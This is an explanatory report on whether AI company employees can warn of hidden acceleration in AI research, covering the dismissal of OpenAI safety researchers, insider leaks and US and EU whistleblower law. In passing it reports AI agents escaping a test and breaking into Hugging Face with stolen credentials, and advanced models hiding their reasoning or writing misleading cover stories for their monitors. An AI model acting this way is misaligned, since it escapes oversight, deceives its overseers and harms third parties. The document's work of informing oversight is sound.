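The dismissal of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni is the best-documented clash between OpenAI and its safety staff. It began with METR's investigation of an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR, which published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team and had coined the term "pacing".

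On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea". About two weeks later the company's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with outside auditors. OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after that, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by whistleblower advocates. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October, when OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

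On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The table combines Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* with what each said elsewhere about the reason they were given.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing its policies for the investigation |
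| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the accident within minutes |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | Board members and senior executives knew of his work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing anything |

Korbak said OpenAI gave him the reason only orally, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The three denied being the source of a September article in The Information about a technique that made the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models harder to monitor. They argued that the leak had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. They had also heard rumours that they had shared a memo meant for the board, but said nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them.

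OpenAI answered the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect this to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It has not published the specific violations.

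The two accounts are partly compatible, since OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak for sending METR something he was not allowed to send, without objecting to his safety concerns. They disagree mainly about whether the rules were clear at the time. The company calls its policies clear, while the researchers describe policies that were changing during an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the rules with their dates. METR also knows what Korbak sent it, so an independent reviewer would not have to rely on either side's word.

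The researchers were most concerned about the effect on staff who remained. They wrote that staff could no longer tell what was allowed if conduct that was normal one month led to dismissal the next. Wang told former colleagues that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. These statements give reason to expect a chilling effect, but they come from people who had just lost their jobs and were defending their conduct.

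Some later events are evidence against a severe chilling effect from the dismissals. Robinson publicly criticised OpenAI two days after news of them, though he was leaving anyway. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but in November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors. That same month, people with knowledge of OpenAI's internal debates were still talking to reporters, though anonymously.

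Employees may still have become more cautious in less visible ways. An engineer might sign a petition but not mention a doubt to an evaluator. Outsiders would not see this, and the evaluator might not notice it either. Evaluators could look for it by recording how many employees decline interviews and how many ask for a manager's permission before answering. Neither OpenAI nor its assessors have published such figures.

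The case also weakens the argument that resident evaluators can replace staff as a source of early warning. Korbak says he was doing an authorised job, which the company had set up so that outsiders could learn what had happened, and was not leaking or whistleblowing. If doing that job can end a career, staff may give evaluators only what they are certain they are allowed to share.

### What more than two dozen sources told Axios

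*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than those they sold, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. The most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

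An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company was responsible for how it used models itself. Anthropic also said it had delayed pre-training a recent model to allow time for more security work. In the replies Mills reports, neither company disputed that it had much stronger models in-house.

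This is an extremely high rate of leaking compared with the secrets that Grimes studied. OpenAI and Anthropic had at least 5,500 staff between them by early 2026. If their combined staff has since doubled to 11,000 and 25 employees spoke to Axios, then 1 in 440 did so, about nine times the highest annual rate that Grimes fitted. The true rate could be lower, since some of the sources may work elsewhere, or higher, since few employees know much about unreleased models. The story also doesn't yet support the fear that automation has left too few people who could leak. AI agents were already doing much of the companies' research, but reporters still found two dozen people to describe the results.

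But the sources shared opinions without revealing how long the new models had been in use, how much research the models did or whether progress was speeding up. "Many employees" could mean a tenth of the research staff or most of it. Reporters also tend to hear from worried employees, because contented ones have less reason to talk. Part of the news was already public. Four days earlier an Anthropic mathematician had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with an unreleased version of Claude, and METR had published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic.

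The most useful disclosure, according to the sources, was that people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. If that happened, outsiders would lose one of their few independent signs of progress. Before any company had announced a decision, employees had in effect warned that hidden acceleration might become easier.

### Do staff agree on what an intelligence explosion would look like?

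Warnings about accelerating AI progress are easier to give and to believe if insiders agree on what they are looking for. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The participants worked at universities and at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

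Most of the 25 also expected AI to improve at coding and mathematics, then gradually go from assisting with AI development to doing it on its own. They disagreed about how soon this would happen, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the most capable research systems for internal use, which is what the Axios sources described a year later.

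The participants agreed about the stage that is already visible but disagreed about the stage that would matter most, so staff are a less reliable source of early warning of an intelligence explosion. Two researchers could watch agents take over the same experiments and disagree about whether they were seeing the start of an explosion or a better tool. French-Owen noticed that OpenAI's safety work focused more on practical dangers such as bioweapons than on an intelligence explosion, so many staff may not have been looking for one.

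The sample was small and deliberately chosen, and opinions may have changed since. By August 2026, Booth (2026) reported in *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* that people building AI feared progress would soon accelerate violently. But people who share this fear may not agree on how to tell when it has come true. Even METR's staff disagreed about how much faster research had become when they looked at Anthropic's code figures.

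Staff could avoid much of this disagreement by reporting measurements. Suppose one improvement in a company's models took eight months, the next of the same size took five, and the one after that took three. An employee could disclose those numbers without having to persuade anyone that they amounted to an explosion. Nearly all the researchers in the study favoured greater transparency, but they were split over whether regulators should set fixed "red lines". This suggests they would more readily support reporting such numbers than agree on which number should trigger an alarm.

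### What staff did not disclose

On several occasions, outsiders learned something important before any employee disclosed it. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible. According to Koch, OpenAI then kept the takeover of the German wiki quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. Some staff must have known during those weeks, but no employee is known to have gone public.

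Between August and November 2026, Anthropic's internal estimate of its speed-up was higher than its public risk report suggested. This was the closest thing to a direct test of whether staff can give warning of acceleration. Insiders did say that progress was getting faster, and Coxon testified that staff no longer checked AI-written code very carefully. But the public learned of the estimate itself from METR, an evaluator with access to the company's data.

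It was not a very demanding test, because Anthropic had invited METR in and was not trying to hide that research had sped up. A company determined to hide a speedup might produce more whistleblowers, because its staff would have a lie to expose, but it might also frighten them into silence.

Seven of the eight cases in the first table come from OpenAI or Anthropic, which also publish more than most companies about how they use AI in research. Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies have given far fewer warnings about their employers' research. These companies may have less to hide, or their employees may be more loyal, more afraid or less often in contact with reporters.

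Studies of disclosures cannot count the secrets that nobody disclosed, and the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a company is hiding nothing if warnings rarely get through. As a rough example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is hiding a large acceleration. Suppose also that a warning would get through 19 per cent of the time if the company were doing so, as in the earlier illustration of the five steps, and that there are no false alarms. If no warning arrives, the chance of a hidden acceleration falls only to about 8 per cent. If warnings got through 90 per cent of the time, it would fall to about 1 per cent.

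## Which warnings the law protects

Staff at AI companies have said little in public about the speed of research, and the law may be one reason. Whistleblower laws forbid employers to punish staff for certain reports, called protected disclosures. Most of these laws cover reports that the employer has broken the law, but a company can speed up its research and keep quiet about it without breaking the law.

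Suppose an engineer at a large AI company in San Francisco maintains the computers that run its research agents. The usage logs show that AI now does most of the research, and colleagues say that models are improving several times faster than two years ago. The company has not told the public or the government about this. As far as the engineer knows, the company has broken no law and hurt no one.

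Whether the engineer can safely report this depends on whether the law covers the engineer's job and this kind of fact, who receives the report, and what the engineer could recover after retaliation. The table gives short answers for the main laws and one bill.

| Law | Does it cover the engineer? | Does it cover the speed-up? | Who may receive the report? | What could the engineer recover? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
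| California's SB 53 | Only if the job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Only if it creates a specific danger of catastrophe, or the company has violated SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders and legal fees; damages less clear |
| California's general statute | Yes | Only if the company has broken a law | Government agencies, managers, some colleagues | Damages and court orders |
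| New York's general statute | Yes, if New York law applies | If it poses a substantial and specific danger | Public bodies, supervisors | Job and lost pay |
| Illinois's general statute | Yes, if Illinois law applies | If it poses a substantial and specific danger | Government agencies, supervisors, board members | Job and lost pay |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Yes | If the company fails to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Job, double lost pay and damages |
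| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes, if EU law applies | Only if the company has breached EU law | The company, authorities and sometimes the public | Depends on the country |

### Who counts as a covered employee in California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives special protection to covered employees, who are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that causes harm, a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

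It is unclear whether the engineer qualifies. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, explains that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, because part of their job is to prevent the theft of model weights. A narrow reading could include only the safety team, or just the members who deal with catastrophic risk. An engineer who controls access to the computers would have a better claim than one who only keeps them running. The law does not cover contractors, though those who work full-time for one company on long contracts could ask a court to treat them as employees.

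A narrow definition could greatly reduce the chance of a warning. Suppose 300 people know about the speed-up, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting it if the law protects them and a 0.1 per cent chance if it does not. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 95 per cent when the law protects all of them and 44 per cent when it protects only 30. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much legal protection changes an AI employee's willingness to speak.

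Earlier drafts of SB 53 covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The San Francisco Public Press traced the narrower wording to amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details, and his office declined to say who had taken part in the process. According to a California State Assembly analysis, some advocates might not have had time to update their positions after the late changes. Two groups that had supported the early draft, The Signals Network and Oakland Privacy, criticised the final protections.

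### Whether speed is a catastrophic risk

A covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. It is not enough that a single incident could pass SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also do one of three things:

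- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Fast research is not on this list. The engineer would have to argue that it makes one of these events foreseeable, most plausibly a loss of control. Reporting only that research is three times faster would probably not be enough. The engineer would have a stronger case with evidence that agents were changing the training process without review, that one agent had recently disabled its monitoring, and that the next model would be much better at cyberattacks. But an employee who sees only usage logs may have no such evidence.

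LawAI worries that the high threshold will deter people from reporting, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk with much confidence. Read literally, the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths, or of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents. Hidden acceleration could also do serious harm that doesn't fit the definition well, such as suddenly concentrating economic or military power in one company.

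SB 53 protects covered employees who report a foreseeable catastrophe before it happens. A table in the Public Press article wrongly says the law offers no protection before harm occurs. Most kinds of critical safety incident do require earlier harm, but the law uses that term to define who is covered, not as a condition for reporting a danger.

### When a company's own promises make speed reportable

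The law is more likely to protect the engineer if the company has made a promise or public statement about the pace of research. A large developer breaks California law if it violates its own safety framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, therefore protects any employee who reports such a violation to the government. The engineer would not need to be a covered employee or to predict a catastrophe.

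Safety frameworks can be specific about speed. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set one threshold at a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. If a company with such a rule in force passed the threshold and kept developing without specifying adequate safeguards, any employee who reasonably believed this had happened could report it. If research were only three times as fast, employees would have nothing to report under that rule. The company could also raise the threshold, though SB 53 would require it to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

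Reporting a false statement would be harder. An employee might have found Anthropic's public wording about its speed-up in August 2026 unhelpful, but would have struggled to call it false. If a company had said nothing about its pace, its staff would have even less to report.

The engineer may also not know whether the company has informed the government. SB 53 does not require large developers to show staff the confidential risk summaries they send to the state. The law's reasonable cause standard helps because it protects an honest and reasonable report even if the report turns out to be wrong. LawAI notes that a company has a reason to tell employees which incidents it has reported, since this would prevent unnecessary complaints to the attorney general.

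### Where a Californian report can go

Under SB 53, covered employees can report catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. Under section 1102.5, employees can report a suspected violation to any government or law enforcement agency, or to someone inside the company who can deal with it.

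Neither law explicitly protects disclosures to journalists or the public. Neither lists outside evaluators as recipients either, even though METR's staff would understand the engineer's evidence better than most officials. A company can authorise its employees to speak to an evaluator, but their protection then depends on the company's rules. A dispute over those rules can end in dismissal, as it did for Tomek Korbak at OpenAI. Evaluators have little protection themselves, because SB 53 covers the developer's employees and METR's staff are not employed by the developer.

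Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for covered employees. They must give the person who made the report a monthly update, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, though they may leave out any officer or director accused of wrongdoing. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not stop a company from trying to identify the person who made the report. If only 30 people can use the channel and two of them have seen a particular log, anonymity gives little protection to either of them when reporting what is in it.

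Any covered employee who believes in good faith that there is a danger can use the internal channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company found out who sent the report and retaliated.

A report to the attorney general has an uncertain effect. The office can pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of staff reports, with identifying details left out. The summary might show that someone had warned about the pace of research, but probably not at which company.

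The law does more to help the engineer fight a dismissal. The engineer must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway. The court can issue a temporary order while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. For reports under section 1102.5, another California law presumes retaliation if the employer acts against the employee within 90 days, but the employer can rebut the presumption.

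Lawyers disagree about what damages a whistleblower could recover. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for providing neither compensatory nor punitive damages. LawAI expects the wider Labor Code to provide damages. SB 53 adds to other legal remedies without replacing them, which supports LawAI's view, but the engineer might have to pay for a long case to settle the question. LawAI puts the state's penalty for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in about every ten minutes.

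### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act does not protect whistleblowers. Its original version protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns, but lawmakers later removed that section. The law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) attributes the removal to the amendments signed in March 2026, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* places it in an earlier amendment.

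New York's general whistleblower law could protect the engineer better than SB 53 would. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if the company has broken no law. According to LawAI, a danger to a single person can qualify. The engineer would still need evidence of danger as well as speed, but would not have to predict 50 deaths.

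In Illinois, the general law is also more useful than the AI law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* (SB 315) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and defines a covered employee almost exactly as California does. It requires an anonymous channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California's SB 53 already requires all three, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as an advance on California. SB 315 lacks SB 53's provisions on burden of proof, legal fees and temporary court orders, and does not itself give employees a right to sue.

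Illinois's Whistleblower Act protects any employee who tells a government agency, supervisor or board member about a practice that the employee believes in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger. SB 315 added another provision, which bars retaliation against an employee for disclosing in good faith any violation of the new AI law. Unlike the Act's main provisions, this one does not name the permitted recipients, so read literally, it could protect someone who told a journalist or a resident evaluator about a violation. Courts have not yet had a chance to decide whether lawmakers intended this.

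Connecticut's SB 5 follows the Californian model. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, its ban on retaliation took effect on 1 October 2026, and large developers must have anonymous channels by 1 January 2027. The differences between state laws have limited effect because most employees who work on frontier models are in California and cannot simply choose the protection of New York or Illinois.

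### The federal patchwork

No federal law gives private-sector employees general protection for whistleblowing. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a patchwork of laws for particular industries and subjects. These laws protect railway workers who report safety violations and food workers who report breaches of food law, but there is no equivalent for AI.

Securities law could help if the company misled investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and can apply to private companies. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede such reports, including through confidentiality agreements. Current and former OpenAI staff relied on this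 rule in 2024 when their lawyers complained to the SEC about the company's contracts.

If the engineer's company listed its shares, it would have to make regular statements to investors, and the engineer could report any that were misleading. Suppose the company stated in its annual report that AI had only a modest effect on the pace of research, while its internal figures showed a threefold increase. A reasonable investor would probably want to know that. But silence alone would not usually be fraud, and investors might have welcomed the concealed news. The engineer would have a clearer case if the company hid the speed-up while buying back shares, because the sellers might have held out for a higher price had they known.

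Whether a law protects a whistleblower can depend on how it defines the employees it covers. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote the whistleblower provision of Sarbanes-Oxley, complained that the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it can also protect employees of a public company's contractors. If an AI law defines "covered employee" vaguely, it could also take years to settle whom the law protects.

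Federal law also protects employees of government contractors who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, including substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, so the law may protect some AI staff who report a danger that breaks no law. They would still have to show a specific danger, and the company could argue that its internal research was unrelated to its government contract.

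Someone who reports a danger that involves no violation of law could be protected from dismissal and still face a trade-secret claim. A trade secret is information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret and that is valuable because others do not know it. A company might claim that even its speed-up figure qualifies. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer suspects no violation, so the immunity may not apply.

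### The bills in Congress

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792, in May 2025, and the House has a matching bill, H.R.3460. In July 2026, AIWI was still urging Congress to pass the legislation. If it does not pass before the current session ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The bill would cover the engineer, former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports of federal violations and of a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer would not have to predict a number of deaths or a single incident. They could use evidence of a national security threat, such as a speed-up that had far outpaced the company's protection against theft by foreign spies. Speed alone might be too general to count as a specific danger.

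The report could go to the US attorney general, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or someone in the company able to stop the misconduct. An engineer who proved retaliation could get their job back, double their lost pay with interest, compensation and legal costs. The company could not use a contract to remove these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration. The engineer would normally have six years to bring a complaint.

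Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but propose many amendments on behalf of AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a research group. They object mainly to wording that protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, because a whistleblower might have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. A company that had set up a committee or added some monitoring could argue that it had responded, and courts might take years to settle what counts as appropriate.

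Several of the other gaps would matter in a case of hidden acceleration:

- The bill covers violations of federal law but not state law, so it would not protect a report that a company had broken SB 53 unless the report also described a qualifying danger.
- It leaves out employees of outside evaluators. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, which would include METR's team at Anthropic.
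- It does not address visas. An engineer whose right to stay in the United States depends on the employer could lose that right long before winning a case.
- It makes confidentiality agreements unenforceable against a protected report, but does not forbid companies to use agreements that frighten people out of making one.
- It contains no fines. Gitau and colleagues suggest up to 1 per cent of worldwide revenue per violation, or $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

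They also recommend protecting whistleblowers who go public if official channels have failed, would be futile or would be too slow for an imminent danger. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, advise against such protection because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Both guides appeared in July 2026, and Ganz and Koch contributed to both. The disagreement matters for hidden acceleration because a report that stays inside a government agency warns the public only if the agency acts.

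Ganz and Koch also point out that many safety researchers report dangers as part of their normal work. Lawyers call this duty speech, and some state laws do not clearly protect it. An employer could argue that such a researcher was doing their job and not whistleblowing. The people most qualified to recognise a speed-up could then have weaker protection than colleagues who found the same evidence by chance.

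Section 113 of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026, concerns retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft defines catastrophic risk much as California does, with the same thresholds for deaths and damage, but does not require the harm to come from a single incident. It would still exclude a speed-up that could not be linked to a weapon, an autonomous crime or a loss of control. S.1792's test of substantial and specific danger fits the engineer's case better.

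The draft might help more through its audits. Large developers would have to give licensed auditors access to staff, records and systems, and undergo a full audit every six months. The engineer could then reveal the speed-up by answering an auditor's question, without deciding whether to become a whistleblower. But the draft would bring state laws on AI model development under federal control. If that displaced SB 53, the engineer would lose that law's protections and have to rely on section 113.

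### European law

The EU Whistleblower Directive protects a much wider group than SB 53. It covers employees, contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Since 2 August 2026 it has applied to reports that a company has breached the EU's AI Act. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months, so the engineer would have some idea whether anyone was acting on it.

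People can also go public and keep their protection if they have reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest. No American law in the table protects public disclosure as clearly.

But the Directive protects reports of breaches of EU law, and the AI Act sets no limit on the speed of research. The Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an engineer could report a company that had ignored a risk of losing control. This is less certain for an unreleased model, such as one doing the company's AI research, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

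The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, opened a reporting tool in November 2025. People can report anonymously, send documents and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. An engineer in San Francisco could also send a report, but might struggle to use European law against an American employer. The legal protection is more useful to staff in Paris or Dublin, if their company lets them see enough of the research.

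### If the government classified the research

Only the government can classify information, and it can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. A private company cannot make its research a state secret by marking it confidential. But if the work became a government project, an engineer who gave classified details to a journalist could face prosecution, and ordinary whistleblower law would offer little defence.

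The engineer could still report to some officials. Staff and contractors of intelligence agencies can take certain concerns to an inspector general and, through a set procedure, to the congressional intelligence committees. They must report to people cleared to receive the information, over systems cleared to carry it. These channels would be most useful if one part of the government were hiding the project from another, but they would do little to inform the public.

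State protection would also weaken. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. A secrecy clause in such a contract might therefore override the engineer's right to report. The EU Directive leaves the protection of classified information to national and EU secrecy rules. Even Gitau and colleagues, who want to protect public disclosure, would exclude classified information.

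### What company policies add

Companies can promise more than the law requires. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in October 2024, gives staff several ways to report breaches of law or company policy, including an anonymous hotline. It forbids retaliation for good-faith reports and confirms that confidentiality agreements do not prevent staff from reporting to government agencies.

Anthropic made more specific promises in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy published the same month. Staff could anonymously tell a designated officer if the company was not following the policy, and Anthropic promised a way to take reports to the board. It also said it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public or disclosing that such an agreement existed.

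The engineer could use OpenAI's policy for a wider range of complaints, while Anthropic's promises dealt more directly with public criticism. Neither allowed staff to publish confidential figures about the pace of research. An Anthropic employee could have said publicly that progress was frighteningly fast, as several have, but might not have been allowed to say how fast. Policies are also weaker than laws because companies can change them and are usually the first to interpret them. In the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, the two sides disagreed about whether the rules had been clear.

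Ganz and Koch recommend that a company's board, rather than its executives or in-house lawyers, control the internal reporting channel. This matters more for hidden acceleration than for most complaints, because executives would probably have decided to keep the speed-up secret. Directors may have approved it too, in which case an internal report would alert the people responsible but no one outside the company.

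### Trade secrets and the fear of unmanageable companies

Employers have two main objections to broader protection. The first is that employees could reveal valuable research and claim they were giving a warning. LawAI agrees that a law protecting every disclosure about advanced models would be a mistake. Under such a law, a company could hire a rival's researcher to obtain the rival's methods, which would reduce the reward for inventing them. Public disclosures could also help criminals or foreign governments copy dangerous abilities.

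The second is that a company could become impossible to manage if thousands of employees could challenge its decisions and claim protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored SB 53, told the Public Press that covering too many people would lead more of them to use the law unfairly. For example, an employee who expected to be dismissed could file a weak report first to make the dismissal look like retaliation. Gandhi said the aim was to balance public protection with companies' concern for their trade secrets.

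The first objection is strongest against public disclosure and much weaker against confidential reports to government. None of these laws would protect an employee who passed a training method to a rival. The Defend Trade Secrets Act already lets people give trade secrets to officials in confidence when they suspect a crime, and lawmakers could extend that immunity to reports of serious dangers. They could also limit what a report may contain. The engineer can reveal that agents do 80 per cent of the research without explaining how the agents work, and officials could ask for more only if they needed it to verify the claim.

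But a government office that received such reports would become a target for spies, and state officials may not be equipped to protect the secrets of several AI companies. SB 53 exempts staff reports from public records requests and tells officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them, but these rules do not secure the computer systems that store the reports. A single agency with secure systems and technical staff is probably the best solution. It would also help address LawAI's concern that nobody now has both the expertise to judge a report and the power to act on it.

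The fear that companies would become unmanageable has less support. According to the Public Press, federal law protects employees and contractors in aviation, car manufacturing and railways when they report safety hazards, even if nobody has broken the law. Companies in those industries still dismiss people and keep secrets. SB 53 also lets a company discipline a covered employee for unrelated conduct, and a company with good records should be able to show that a dismissal had nothing to do with a report. The higher standard of proof makes it harder for a company with weak records to defend a dismissal, which some employers will reasonably dislike.

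AI companies could argue that a broad law would produce more mistaken reports, because a dangerous speed-up is harder to recognise than a cracked rail. That is a fair reason to send reports to experts in confidence, but it doesn't justify protecting only the safety team, because the infrastructure engineer may be the only person who can see how much of the research AI is doing. A law could reduce mistakes by naming a few measurable facts that any employee may report to a particular agency, such as a sustained doubling in the pace of research or a large change in the share of computing power used by research agents. The engineer would then have to show only that the figures were probably right, not that they would lead to a disaster.

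## How equity and rewards affect the decision to speak

An engineer who wins a retaliation case can still end up millions of dollars poorer, because leading AI companies pay their staff largely in equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median pay for engineers at Anthropic of about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Many staff have even more at stake, since shares granted a few years ago may have multiplied in value.

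### How staff earn and sell their equity

Employees earn a grant of equity gradually by staying at the company, which is called vesting. A common schedule takes four years, and nothing vests until the end of the first. Someone who resigns or loses their job normally keeps the vested part and forfeits the rest.

Many grants are stock options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed price. Anthropic's staff held options with an average price of $2.91 when the company sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. An engineer with 100,000 options at that price would gain about $8 million before tax. If half the options had not yet vested, dismissal would cost the engineer $4 million, or 13 to 17 years of the median engineer's cash pay.

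Vested shares in a private company are hard to sell. Staff mostly have to wait for the company to arrange a sale, in which outside investors or the company itself buy shares at a set price. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that control over these sales gives companies leverage over staff. If the company leaves a critic out of a sale, that person might hold shares worth millions on paper and still struggle to pay a lawyer.

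A public listing lets staff sell their shares on the stock market without the company's help, but usually not straight away. Under a lock-up, existing shareholders agree not to sell for a set period, so that many sales at once do not push down the price.

| Stage | What speaking up could cost |
|---|---|
| Equity has not vested | All of it, if the company dismisses the employee |
| Equity has vested, company is private | Access to share sales; the equity itself, if a contract lets the company cancel it |
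| Company has listed, lock-up applies | Any fall in the share price before the employee can sell |
| Lock-up has ended | Little, once the employee has sold |

Even after a lock-up ends, an employee who plans to reveal something important cannot safely sell their shares first. Trading on significant nonpublic information is generally illegal, so the employee may have to sell long before speaking or hold the shares while the market reacts. That reaction is hard to predict for news of hidden acceleration, because investors might welcome the news that a company's research had doubled in speed unless they expected the government to intervene. Dismissal is therefore probably a bigger financial threat to the employee than a fall in the share price.

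### What staff hold at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its staff held about 1.77 billion options and 1.03 billion restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest. At the listing price this equity was worth $232.5 billion, or an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Those figures are before the roughly $5 billion staff would have to pay to exercise all the options, and before tax, which would be large for many of them.

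The average is also much higher than what a typical employee holds. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites estimates that nearly every employee became a millionaire, that up to 2,800 had more than $10 million and that 600 early employees had more than $100 million. If those estimates are right, the median is probably near $10 million. None of these figures separates vested from unvested equity, so we can't tell how much employees would lose if dismissed.

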